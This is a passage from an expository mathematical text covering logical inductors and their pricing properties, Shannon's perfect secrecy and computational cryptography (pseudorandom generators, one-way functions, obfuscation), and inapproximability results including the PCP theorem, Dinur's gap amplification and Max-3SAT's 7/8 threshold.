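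The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program searches through lists of rational prices until it finds a list at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n. These gains add up to at most \$1 over all days.

The construction also limits what any one trader can win. Since the combined trader gains less than \$1 and the other versions lose at most \$2, the version of trader k with budget b wins at most $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. The reasoner's loss is therefore finite, but the guarantee is extremely weak. For the hundredth trader on the list and a budget of \$10, the limit is about $4 \times 10^{33}$ dollars.

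### Patterns that the prices must reflect

If the prices lacked any of the good properties established in the main theorems, a trader could exploit them. One of these properties is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below \$0.40 and rising above \$0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least \$0.20 each time.

The limits are also coherent. If a theorem's price converged to \$0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share a day, gaining about \$0.10 on each. Similar trades work against any other violation of the probability axioms.

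The more surprising results concern sentences that haven't been proved yet. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic can't prove this in general. The claim for each particular input n can still be proved by running the program. A trader can buy a share in the nth claim if its price on day n is below \$0.99, then wait for the proof before buying another. It never risks more than \$0.99 and gains at least a cent every time, so it can find such prices only finitely often. The same reasoning works for any threshold below \$1, so the day-n price of the nth claim approaches \$1, however long the program takes to run.

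The day-n prices of the claims that the output is 0, that it is 1 and that it is 2 must also have a sum that approaches \$1, even if none of the claims is predictable. If there are no usable patterns, the prices settle on frequencies. Suppose the nth claim is that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. If no feasible method can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the day-n price approaches \$0.10.

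Frequencies can be misleading when truths come in blocks. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one distant digit of π. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence credence 0.5. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that block are true, and if the block of 10,000 is then false, at least 90% are false. Here the criterion guarantees only that the average price keeps coming back close to the actual share of truths.

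The prices also give a partial answer to Turing's halting problem. If a program can quickly write out a list of other programs that all halt, the day-n price of "the nth program halts" approaches \$1. If instead none of the listed programs halt, the day-n price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero for any computable function f. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem. If arithmetic can't prove that a particular program runs forever, the price of "it halts" stays above zero in the limit.

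### Sentences that arithmetic can't decide

This is because the limiting price of every undecidable sentence is strictly between \$0 and \$1. Suppose the price of such a sentence approached zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below \$0.50, another when it fell below \$0.25, and so on, spending less than \$1 in total. The sentence is always true in some plausible world, and in that world each share is worth \$1. A similar selling strategy keeps the price from approaching \$1.

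A logical inductor violates the Gaifman condition, because it becomes certain of every instance of some general claims without becoming certain of the claims themselves. The consistency of arithmetic is one such claim. For any computable function f, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches \$1. But arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so the price of "no proof of a contradiction exists" stays below \$1 even in the limit.

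No other computable method could avoid this while remaining coherent in the limit. If a program's estimates converge, a formula of arithmetic can define the credences they converge to. By the last section's argument from Tarski's theorem, coherent credences that a formula can define cannot both satisfy the Gaifman condition and give 1 to the axioms of arithmetic. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Demski proved a stronger version in 2013, assuming only a very weak form of coherence and that undecidable sentences have credences strictly between 0 and 1.

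### Prices of sentences about prices

A logical inductor also has nearly accurate beliefs about its own prices. For any quickly computable sequence of tolerances $\delta_n$ that shrinks to zero, there is a sequence of errors $\varepsilon_n$ that also shrinks to zero and satisfies two conditions. If the nth sentence's price on day n is between a and b, and more than $\delta_n$ from either end, then the statement "this price is between a and b" has a price of at least $1 - \varepsilon_n$ that day. If the nth sentence's price is outside the interval by more than $\delta_n$, the statement's price is at most $\varepsilon_n$.

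The strict principle of Christiano and colleagues gave complete certainty about every such interval, but no program can compute the probabilities that satisfy it. A program can compute a logical inductor's prices, but the inductor is only nearly certain about them, and only after some unknown day.

Now let the nth sentence be "the price of this sentence on day n is below \$0.50". If that price were below \$0.45 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true. A trader could buy a share of each, wait until the theorem list confirmed that day's price, and gain at least \$0.55 each time. If the price were above \$0.55 infinitely often, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for any other margin, so the price approaches \$0.50.

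Continuity makes such a price possible. Without it, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below \$0.50 and sell one otherwise, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at \$0.45 and sells at \$0.55 must make no trade at some price in between. The price ends up so close to \$0.50 that traders can't predict whether it will be above or below, and the fraction of these sentences that are true repeatedly comes close to one half.

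Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about trust in later prices. Roughly, today's credence in a sentence, given that its price will be above \$0.95 on some later day, should be at least about 0.95. An exact version would fail for the sentence "my price on that day will be below \$0.50", since a price of \$0.50 or more would make it false. The theorem avoids this by giving only partial weight to prices just above the threshold. Cieśliński and colleagues showed that an exact principle of self-trust can lead to a contradiction, which the weaker requirement avoids here.

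### What it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If the combined trader's order involves 100 sentences, the algorithm has up to $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations of true and false to check for each list of prices, and there are about $10^{200}$ lists even if prices have to be in whole cents.

No algorithm can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. If one could, a trader could calculate the day-n price of "today's price of this sentence is below \$0.50" before placing its order. It could then determine whether the sentence was true, and buy one share if it was or sell one if it wasn't. This order doesn't depend on the posted price, so it is continuous, and it gains about \$0.50 each time. A logical inductor must therefore use more computing power than the traders that cannot exploit it.

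It is also impossible to compute, for every sentence, a day after which its price stays within 0.1 of its limit. If a program could do this, another program could run the market until that day and use the price to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which the original impossibility result rules out. The prices therefore have no computable rate of convergence.

The criterion doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day either. Setting all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23 doesn't stop it from meeting the criterion, because a bettor can't make unlimited profits from one bad day. The same is true of the first trillion days. On day 17, "A and B" might cost \$0.12 while B alone costs \$0.01, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such conditional probabilities at 100%.

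### Decisions and bets that never settle

A logical inductor doesn't choose which questions to think about or what to do with the answers. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer address decisions in a theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent repeatedly faces choices, which may include bets on digits of π. It has to keep testing efficiently computable hypotheses that predict high rewards, and follow those that produce the rewards they predict.

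Bets of this kind pay out at a known time. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) propose a market for claims that may never be settled. They object that logical induction takes a formal theory as given and so can't explain why we should trust that theory. Their further claim that it establishes no relation between "some number has this property" and its instances is too strong, because in the limit the price of the general claim is at least as high as that of any instance. But the price can stay higher than the instances justify, as it does for "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction".

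Settling such bets by checking more and more numbers can give the wrong answer forever. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true of the numbers from 0 to t, for every t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead let the holder of a bet on "some number has the property" choose a finite set and exchange the bet for one that at least one number in the set has the property. For "every number has the property", the opponent chooses the finite set, and the holder wins only if all its members have the property. After enough exchanges, an ordinary calculation can settle the bet.

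The drawback is that prices no longer measure the probability that a claim is true. Someone may be certain that some number has a property without knowing how large that number might be. She then cannot choose a finite set that is sure to win, so the bet may be worth much less than \$1 to her.

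## Secrecy against limited opponents: from Shannon's bound to modern cryptography

A logical inductor is safe only from bettors with limited computing power. Similarly, almost every cipher in use today would fail against an opponent with unlimited time. Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, and most ciphers use much shorter keys.

### Perfect secrecy

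Claude Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, considered two people who share a secret key and an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted message, or ciphertext. The eavesdropper knows how the cipher works but not the key. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext never changes the probability she assigns to any message, whatever she believed beforehand. Shannon showed that a cipher has this property exactly when, for a random key, each ciphertext has the same probability whichever message is encrypted.

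The one-time pad meets this requirement. The key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender adds the two bit by bit without carrying. For example, the message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101, and adding the key again recovers the message. For any $n$-bit message and ciphertext, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext, so every ciphertext has probability $2^{-n}$, whatever the message.

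The drawback is that the key is long and can safely encrypt only one message. If the sender uses it twice, adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key and reveals the sum of the messages.

Shannon proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as messages. Perfect secrecy requires that every message be able to produce any ciphertext that sometimes occurs, so for each message at least one key must produce that ciphertext. No key can do this for two messages, because the recipient couldn't tell which one the sender meant, so each message needs a different key. To send a one-gigabyte file with perfect secrecy, two people must first share a gigabyte of key. Shannon thought perfect secrecy might be worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or when there are only a few possible messages, such as yes and no.

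### A small leak barely helps

Suppose the ciphertext may leak a little information about the message. The eavesdropper applies a yes-or-no test to the ciphertext, and the test's advantage is the difference between the probabilities of a yes for two different messages. The tolerance ε is the largest advantage allowed for any test and any two messages. With an advantage of ε, she can correctly guess which of two equally likely messages was sent with probability $\frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$.

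Dodis, in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited*, proves that against an unlimited opponent this hardly shortens the key. His argument can be adapted to find two particular messages that the opponent can tell apart. Let there be $K$ keys and $M$ messages, with $K$ smaller than $M$. Encrypt some message $m_0$ with a random key, then decrypt the ciphertext with every possible key. This gives a list of at most $K$ messages. A message drawn at random is on the list with probability at most $K/M$, so there is a particular message $m_1$ that is on it with probability at most $K/M$. But if the ciphertext came from $m_1$, then $m_1$ is certain to be on the list. The test "is $m_1$ on the list?" therefore has an advantage of at least

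$$1 - \frac{K}{M}.$$

If the key is one bit shorter than the message, $K/M$ is 1/2, so the advantage is at least 1/2 and the eavesdropper can guess correctly at least 75% of the time. If the key is ten bits shorter, she can guess correctly at least 99.95% of the time. Allowing a leak of ε shortens the key by at most $\log_2(1/(1-\varepsilon))$ bits. For ε = 1% this is about 0.0145 bits, however long the message is.

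Shannon's limit is therefore robust when we measure the leak in this way. Allowing occasional decryption errors doesn't reduce the number of keys needed by much either. If the recipient gets the wrong message with probability γ, Dodis's bound falls only to $M(1 - \varepsilon - \gamma)$. *Quantum Encryption and Generalized Quantum Shannon Impossibility* (2018) extends the limit to quantum messages, which need an ordinary key roughly twice as long as the message, even if small errors in secrecy and decryption are allowed.

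### Limiting the opponent

The test in this proof tries every key. For a 128-bit key, a computer that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. It therefore seems reasonable to consider only tests that an opponent could feasibly run.

Dodis shows that limiting the opponent to fast tests isn't enough by itself. Suppose we require that no fast test have any advantage at all. If some ciphertext is more likely for one message than for another, a test that simply checks for that ciphertext has a positive advantage and takes almost no time. The requirement is therefore equivalent to perfect secrecy, and Shannon's bound applies in full.

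Letting the probabilities differ by a small factor, as in differential privacy, is not enough either. Dodis, Fuller and Golovnev (2013), in *Optimality of One-time MACs and Shannon Impossibility*, consider an eavesdropper who guesses a single key, decrypts with it, and checks whether the result is $m_1$. The probability that it is $m_1$ is at least $1/K$ if the message was $m_1$ and, for a suitable choice of $m_1$, at most $1/M$ if the message was $m_0$. When the key is one bit too short, the first probability is at least twice the second. But with a 128-bit key, the difference between them can be as small as about $10^{-39}$, which is too small to be useful to her.

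To beat Shannon's bound, we therefore have to limit the opponent and also allow her a tiny advantage. Boaz Barak's lecture notes on cryptography define both in terms of the key length $n$. The opponent must run in time polynomial in $n$, and her advantage must be negligible, meaning that for every constant $c$, it is smaller than $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible but $1/n^{10}$ isn't. Under these definitions, a negligible chance of success stays negligible even if the opponent repeats an attack a polynomial number of times. A cipher is computationally secure if, for every two messages, every polynomial-time test has at most a negligible advantage.

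This definition guarantees nothing about a key of any particular length. For practical purposes, Barak defines a scheme as having $t$ bits of security if no opponent who takes at most $2^t$ steps can correctly guess which of two messages was sent with probability greater than $\frac12 + 2^{-t}$.

### What an eavesdropper can learn

Modern definitions of this kind go back to *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984). Goldwasser and Micali studied public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. Their polynomial security requires that no feasible program can find two messages whose ciphertexts a feasible test can tell apart. Their semantic security requires that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, she can also compute without the ciphertext. They describe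 semantic security as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that polynomial security implies semantic security. Suppose a program could use ciphertexts to correctly guess some fact about the message, such as whether it mentions money, noticeably more often than the message probabilities alone allow. It would lose this ability if it were given encryptions of one fixed message instead. So for some message, it must give the right answer noticeably more often than it gives that same answer for the fixed message. The program could then tell encryptions of those two messages apart, which polynomial security rules out. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a simpler proof that the two definitions are equivalent.

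Public-key encryption can't meet either definition if it always encrypts a message in the same way. An eavesdropper who suspects one of two messages can encrypt both and compare the results with the ciphertext she intercepted. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random. The public key in their scheme contains a product $N$ of two large primes and a suitable number $y$ that isn't a square modulo $N$. The sender encrypts a 0 as a random square modulo $N$ and a 1 as $y$ times a random square.

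In a toy version, $N$ is 77 and $y$ is 76. The square of 10 is 23 modulo 77, so 23 can stand for 0. Multiplying 23 by 76 gives 54 modulo 77, so 54 can stand for 1. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can decrypt by dividing by 7 and checking whether the remainder is a square modulo 7. Dividing 23 leaves 2, which is a square, and dividing 54 leaves 5, which isn't. For large $N$, nobody knows a fast way to decrypt on an ordinary computer without the factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that their scheme is secure if no such method exists.

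### Stretching a short key

For two people who already share a key, a pseudorandom generator is enough. This is a fast program $G$ that turns $n$ random bits into a longer string. Every polynomial-time test must have at most a negligible advantage in telling this string from a truly random one of the same length. An unlimited opponent can tell the two apart by listing all of the generator's possible outputs. If the output has $2n$ bits, there are at most $2^n$ of these among the $2^{2n}$ possible strings.

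The sender encrypts as with the one-time pad, but adds $G(k)$ to the message instead of the short key $k$. Anyone who could break this cipher could also break the generator. Suppose an eavesdropper can correctly guess, with probability $\frac12 + a$, which of two messages was sent. We can then test whether a string is truly random by choosing one of the two messages at random, adding the string to it and showing her the result.

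- If the string is truly random, she is looking at a one-time pad, so she guesses correctly exactly half the time.
- If the string came from the generator, she guesses correctly with probability $\frac12 + a$.

A test that outputs "generator" whenever the eavesdropper is right has advantage $a$. If the eavesdropper is fast, so is the test, so $a$ must be negligible.

A generator that adds one bit to its input can be used repeatedly to produce any polynomial number of bits. Each step turns $n$ bits into $n+1$, outputs one of them and uses the other $n$ as the next input. The security proof replaces the steps by true randomness one at a time. If a test had advantage $a$ against the whole output after $t$ steps, at least one replacement would change its probability of accepting by at least $a/t$, which would break the one-bit generator. A one-gigabyte file takes 8 billion steps. If no feasible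 test has an advantage above $2^{-100}$ against one step, none has an advantage above about $6 \times 10^{-21}$ against the whole file, provided the time limit on tests is lowered slightly to allow for simulating the other steps.

### An unproved assumption

Shannon's bound and the security of the one-time pad are proved without unproven assumptions, but the security of a cipher with a short key depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. A function $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute it, but any polynomial-time program given $f(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function if the opponent has only ordinary, non-quantum computers.

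Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. Impagliazzo and Luby had shown that any cipher that beats Shannon's bound gives a one-way function. Secure ciphers with keys shorter than their messages are therefore possible exactly when one-way functions exist, at least for ordinary computers.

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. It is easy to check whether a proposed input gives the right output, and if P = NP, finding any answer that is easy to check would also be easy. The converse isn't known to hold. As with the computational defence against manipulating elections, P ≠ NP guarantees only that some problems are hard in the worst case, while a cipher needs nearly every random key to be hard to find.

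The evidence that one-way functions exist is mainly that many people have tried and failed to break the candidates. Barak points out that governments and others have strong reasons to invest heavily in breaking widely used ciphers. A large quantum computer could factor $N$ and so break Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, but other candidates have no known fast quantum attack.

### Quantum cryptography without one-way functions

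Recent work suggests that parties with quantum computers may need to assume less. On an ordinary computer, a key-generation program can take its random bits as an explicit input. The function from those bits to the public key must then be one-way, or an eavesdropper could recover the bits and, from them, the secret key. A quantum computer can get randomness by measuring a quantum state, so there may be no such input to recover.

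Barhoush and Behera (2026), in *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions*, trace this line of research to William Kretschmer's 2021 work. These results concern an oracle, an imaginary device that everyone, including the eavesdropper, can consult. In 2024 Goldin, Morimae, Mutreja and Yamakawa described an oracle with which no one-way functions exist but two people can agree on a key by exchanging ordinary messages, provided they store private quantum states. In 2025 Kretschmer, Qian and Tal found an oracle with which P = NP but quantum computers can still perform public-key encryption. Functions that are one-way for quantum computers also exist with that oracle.

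Barhoush and Behera remove both limitations. Their oracle allows secure public-key encryption with ordinary keys and ciphertexts, even though no function that a quantum computer can evaluate is one-way. The proof works because a function must give the same output each time, while key generation and encryption can give different outputs. It covers two somewhat relaxed definitions of a one-way function, but not the weakest they consider, in which a quantum program may choose the inputs and the function need only be consistent on typical ones.

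An oracle result shows that a common kind of proof, which uses an encryption scheme only as a black box, can't derive one-way functions from such encryption. It doesn't show that such encryption exists in the real world. Quantum public-key encryption also still depends on the unproved assumption that one-way puzzles exist. In a one-way puzzle, a quantum program produces a puzzle together with its answer, and another can check answers, but no feasible program can solve the puzzle. This assumption may be weaker than the existence of one-way functions, but the security is still conditional, unlike Shannon's.

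### Hiding how a program works

Some kinds of secrecy are impossible even against opponents with limited computing power. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make its code hard to understand without changing what the program does. A natural requirement is that whatever someone can efficiently compute from the new code, she could also compute just by running the program on inputs of her choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can meet this requirement for every program.

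Their argument starts with two programs that contain the same two long random passwords, $a$ and $b$. Program C outputs $b$ on input $a$ and 0 on any other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on $a$ for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is $b$ and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has rewritten versions of both can give C's code to D and get a 1. If Z, a program that always outputs 0, replaced C, the result would be 0. But someone who can only run the programs would have to guess a password to tell C from Z. Barak and his co-authors then combined C and D into a single program.

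The problem remains even if each rewritten program may be wrong with probability ε on any given input. Running D on C then gives 1 with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$, and running D on Z gives 1 with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. The advantage is at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$, which is far from negligible when ε is small. The version with a single program needs a more complicated argument, which assumes that one-way functions exist.

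Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal that this argument doesn't rule out. It requires only that if two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, no feasible test can tell their rewritten versions apart. It doesn't protect the secret in C and D, because any programs that behave like C and D reveal it.

In 2014 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters built public-key encryption from one-way functions and obfuscation that meets only the weaker goal. The public key is an obfuscated program containing a secret key. The program stretches a random seed into a string $t$, computes a pseudorandom value from $t$ and the secret key, and outputs $t$ along with the sum of that value and the message. The security proof replaces $t$ with a truly random string. The stretching step almost certainly never produces that string, so a second program, whose secret key can't be used to compute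 the string's value, would give the same outputs. Obfuscation hides which of the two programs is the public key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing useful about that value, which hides the message like a one-time pad.

For years, nobody knew how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-tested assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) built it from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. One of the four would fail against a large quantum computer.

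Obfuscation of this kind doesn't guarantee secrecy by itself. If P = NP, one could obfuscate any program with fixed-length inputs by replacing it with the first of the shortest programs that do the same thing, but one-way functions would not exist. Sahai and Waters therefore have to assume one-way functions separately. Barhoush and Behera give a quantum version of the Sahai–Waters construction in which one-way puzzles are enough in place of one-way functions.

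## Nearly best answers to hard problems: inapproximability and the PCP theorem

Modern ciphers depend on problems that nobody can solve quickly, but that kind of difficulty is an obstacle for someone planning delivery routes or drawing up timetables. Settling for a nearly best answer removes the obstacle completely for some hard problems and makes almost no difference for others.

### P, NP and approximation ratios

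P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, it can be hard to tell whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but it is easy to check a proposed colouring. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The limits below all assume that P ≠ NP, which means that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

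In many NP-hard problems, the goal is to find the best of a huge number of possible answers. An algorithm has approximation ratio $r$ if the value of its answer is always at least $r$ times the best possible value when maximizing, or at most $r$ times that value when minimizing. The tolerance ε is the difference between $r$ and 1.

### Knapsack and the travelling salesman

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In the travelling-salesman problem, the aim is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. A fast exact algorithm for either problem could be turned into one for the other.

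One exact method for knapsack goes through the items one at a time and keeps a table of the lightest set found so far for each possible total value. With $n$ items worth up to $v$ dollars each, this takes about $n^2v$ steps. That isn't polynomial time, because adding one digit to the values makes the input only slightly longer but the table ten times larger.

Rounding solves this problem. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to pack on its own, and the most valuable is worth \$1 million. Round every value down to a multiple of \$100 and solve the rounded problem exactly. No item loses more than \$100, so no set loses more than \$10,000, and the chosen set is worth at most \$10,000 less than the best one. The best set is worth at least \$1 million, so the loss is at most 1%. In units of \$100, no item is now worth more than 10,000, so the method takes about 100 million steps. For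 $n$ items and a loss of at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, it takes about $n^3/\varepsilon$ steps, which is polynomial for any fixed $\varepsilon$, so approximating knapsack avoids the difficulty of solving it exactly.

The travelling-salesman problem is the opposite, because no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within any constant ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a tour at most 100 times as long as the shortest. We could use it to quickly solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete and asks whether a tour of a network can visit every point once using only existing links. With 10 points, set the distance between linked points to 1 and all other distances to 1,001. If a Hamiltonian cycle exists, the shortest tour has length 10, so the algorithm must return a tour of length at most 1,000. That tour can't include a distance of 1,001,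 so it is a Hamiltonian cycle. If no Hamiltonian cycle exists, every tour is longer than 1,000. The same argument works for any number of points and any constant ratio.

This argument needs enormous distances, which can't occur if a direct route is never longer than a detour. That case is called metric TSP, and the best algorithm for it cited in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) guarantees a tour at most $1.5 - 10^{-34}$ times as long as the shortest.

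### Seven eighths of the clauses

A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three different variables. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-complete. The goal in Max-3SAT is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

A clause fails for only one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. An algorithm can guarantee this share by setting the variables one at a time. For each variable, it considers both true and false, calculates the average number of clauses satisfied if the remaining variables are set at random, and picks the value with the higher average. The average never falls, so the final assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses.

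Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* proves that no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than this seemingly crude one unless P = NP. For every ε above zero, it is NP-hard to tell fully satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a share 7/8 + ε of the clauses. Guaranteeing more than 7/8 + ε is therefore NP-hard even for satisfiable formulas.

### Why a gap is needed

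An ordinary proof of NP-hardness doesn't rule out approximation. It translates each question into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the proof guarantees only that every assignment fails at least one clause. A formula with a million clauses might have an assignment that satisfies 999,999 of them, and an algorithm that guaranteed 99.9% of the maximum might not distinguish it from a satisfiable formula. The exact versions of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem have the same weakness, since they guarantee only that at least one bad profile exists.

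To rule out approximation, the translation must create a gap. If the answer to the original question is yes, some assignment must satisfy every clause, and if it is no, every assignment must satisfy at most a fixed share $s$ of them. An algorithm with a ratio above $s$ would then satisfy more than a share $s$ of the clauses exactly when the answer is yes, so we could use it to answer the original question.

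The converse also holds, at least for estimating the best value. Suppose a fast algorithm could tell, for every number $c$, whether the best answer is worth at least $c$ or less than $rc$. Running it with different values of $c$ would then estimate the best value to within about a factor of $r$. So if no fast algorithm can estimate the best value this well, some gap must be hard to detect.

### The PCP theorem

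The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several co-authors proved in 1992, creates a gap for every problem in NP. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". The theorem states that for every problem in NP there is a way of writing proofs, and a randomised checker for them, with these properties:

- For a question of length $n$, the checker uses at most $c \log_2 n$ random bits and reads at most $q$ bits of the proof, where $c$ and $q$ don't depend on $n$.
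- If the answer is yes, there is a proof that the checker always accepts.
- If the answer is no, the checker rejects any supposed proof with probability at least 1/2.

Twenty independent checks would therefore accept a false proof less than one time in a million, however long it was. This wouldn't work for ordinary proofs, because a single wrong line can invalidate one and spot checks would probably miss it. Dinur (2007) explains in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* that in the PCP format, any supposed proof of a false statement must have errors in many places. The original construction achieves this with algebraic codes, which the checker tests using tools such as the linearity test.

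The theorem leads to a gap for Max-3SAT as follows:

1. The checker's random bits can take at most $n^c$ different values. Each value determines which $q$ bits of the proof the checker reads.
2. Treat every bit of the proof that the checker might read as a variable. An assignment to these variables is then a supposed proof.
3. For each value of the random bits, write down the condition that the checker would accept. The share of conditions that an assignment breaks is exactly the probability that the checker rejects that proof. If the answer is yes, some assignment meets every condition, and if it is no, every assignment breaks at least half of them.
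4. Rewrite each condition as clauses with three variables each. If $q$ is 10, a condition becomes at most 1,024 clauses with ten variables, one for each combination the checker would reject. Each of these becomes eight shorter clauses with the help of extra variables.

Each condition therefore becomes at most 8,192 clauses, at least one of which fails if the condition does. When the answer is no, every assignment fails at least 1/16,384 of the clauses, however long the formula is. The number of conditions stays polynomial because the verifier uses only logarithmically many random bits, and the number of clauses per condition is bounded by a constant because it reads only a constant number of bits.

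Dinur also explains the reverse direction. If a gap problem of this kind is NP-hard, an assignment can serve as the proof, and the checker can pick one condition at random and read only the variables in it. The PCP theorem is therefore equivalent to the statement that such a problem is NP-hard.

### Dinur's gap amplification

Dinur's proof uses this equivalence. She starts with the problem of colouring a network with three colours, where each link is a constraint that its two ends must differ. If no valid colouring exists, every colouring breaks at least one constraint, but in a network with a million links, the share broken might be only one in a million. Each round of her method at least doubles this share until it reaches a fixed constant, so 20 rounds are enough here. Each round also multiplies the size of the network by at most a constant. Since the number of rounds is logarithmic in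 the original size, the final size is polynomial in it.

Each round has three steps:

- **Preparation.** Dinur gives every point the same number of links and adds links without constraints until the network is an expander, meaning a network with relatively few links in which random walks quickly spread out everywhere. This lowers the share of broken constraints by at most a constant factor.
- **Powering.** The new links are walks of $t$ steps in the old network. Each point's new label lists colours for every point within about $t/2$ steps, and a new constraint checks that the labels at the two ends of a walk agree and obey the old constraints where they meet. A walk of 100 steps is much more likely than a single link to come across a broken constraint. Labels could also contradict each other, but Dinur proves that the share of broken constraints still grows by a factor of order $\sqrt t$,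 until it reaches about $1/\sqrt t$.
- **Composition.** Powering makes the labels very large. With three colours, ten links per point and $t = 4$, a label can cover 100 points, so there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible labels. Dinur replaces each constraint by a group of constraints with a small, fixed set of labels, using a miniature PCP for that constraint alone. This also lowers the share by a constant factor.

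The loss in composition doesn't depend on how large the labels have become. She can therefore choose a $t$ large enough for the gain of order $\sqrt t$ to outweigh both losses, and use the same $t$ in every round.

### From a small gap to 7/8

These methods give only a small gap. Ran Raz's parallel repetition theorem shows that combining several constraints into one widens it. The resulting problem, label cover, assigns each point of a network a label from a large set, and the label at one end of a link determines the label required at the other end. It is NP-hard to tell whether some labelling satisfies every link or none satisfies more than a tiny fraction δ of the links.

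Håstad starts from label cover and constructs a checker that reads only three bits (Harsha and Roy 2010, *Håstad's 3-bit PCP*). He encodes each label as the table of a dictator function. With $k$ labels, the table for label $i$ lists the $i$th bit of every $k$-bit string.

A simplified version of the checker adds noise to the linearity test. It picks random strings $x$ and $y$, flips each bit of $x+y$ with probability ε to get $z$, and accepts if $f(x) + f(y) = f(z)$. A dictator passes with probability 1 − ε. Parities of more than one bit also always pass the original test, but noise makes them fail more often than dictators. With ε at 1%, a parity of 500 bits passes only about 50.002% of the time.

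Each possible check is an equation in three bits. The construction therefore shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems of such equations in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of them from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1/2 + ε. The gap between 1 − ε and 1 matters because Gaussian elimination quickly finds an assignment that satisfies every equation if one exists.

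An equation in three bits is equivalent to four 3SAT clauses, one for each assignment of the bits that violates it. When an equation fails, exactly one of its clauses fails. If about half the equations fail, about 1/8 of the clauses fail, which gives the threshold of 7/8 for formulas that are nearly satisfiable. Håstad needed a different test to extend this to fully satisfiable formulas.

### Max-Cut and the unique games conjecture

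Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random division puts half the links between the groups on average. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm with an approximation ratio of about 0.878.

Their algorithm assigns each point a unit vector so that linked points are as nearly opposite as possible. A link whose vectors are at an angle θ contributes $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$ to the total that the algorithm maximises. A division into two groups corresponds to using only two opposite vectors, so the highest total is at least the size of the best cut. The algorithm then divides the vectors by a random plane through the origin, which separates the ends of the link with probability $\theta/\pi$. The ratio of this probability to the link's contribution is smallest at an angle of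 about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742, the contribution is 0.845, and the ratio is 0.878.

Without further assumptions, researchers have proved only that achieving a ratio above 16/17 (about 0.941) is NP-hard. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that beating the algorithm's ratio would refute the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

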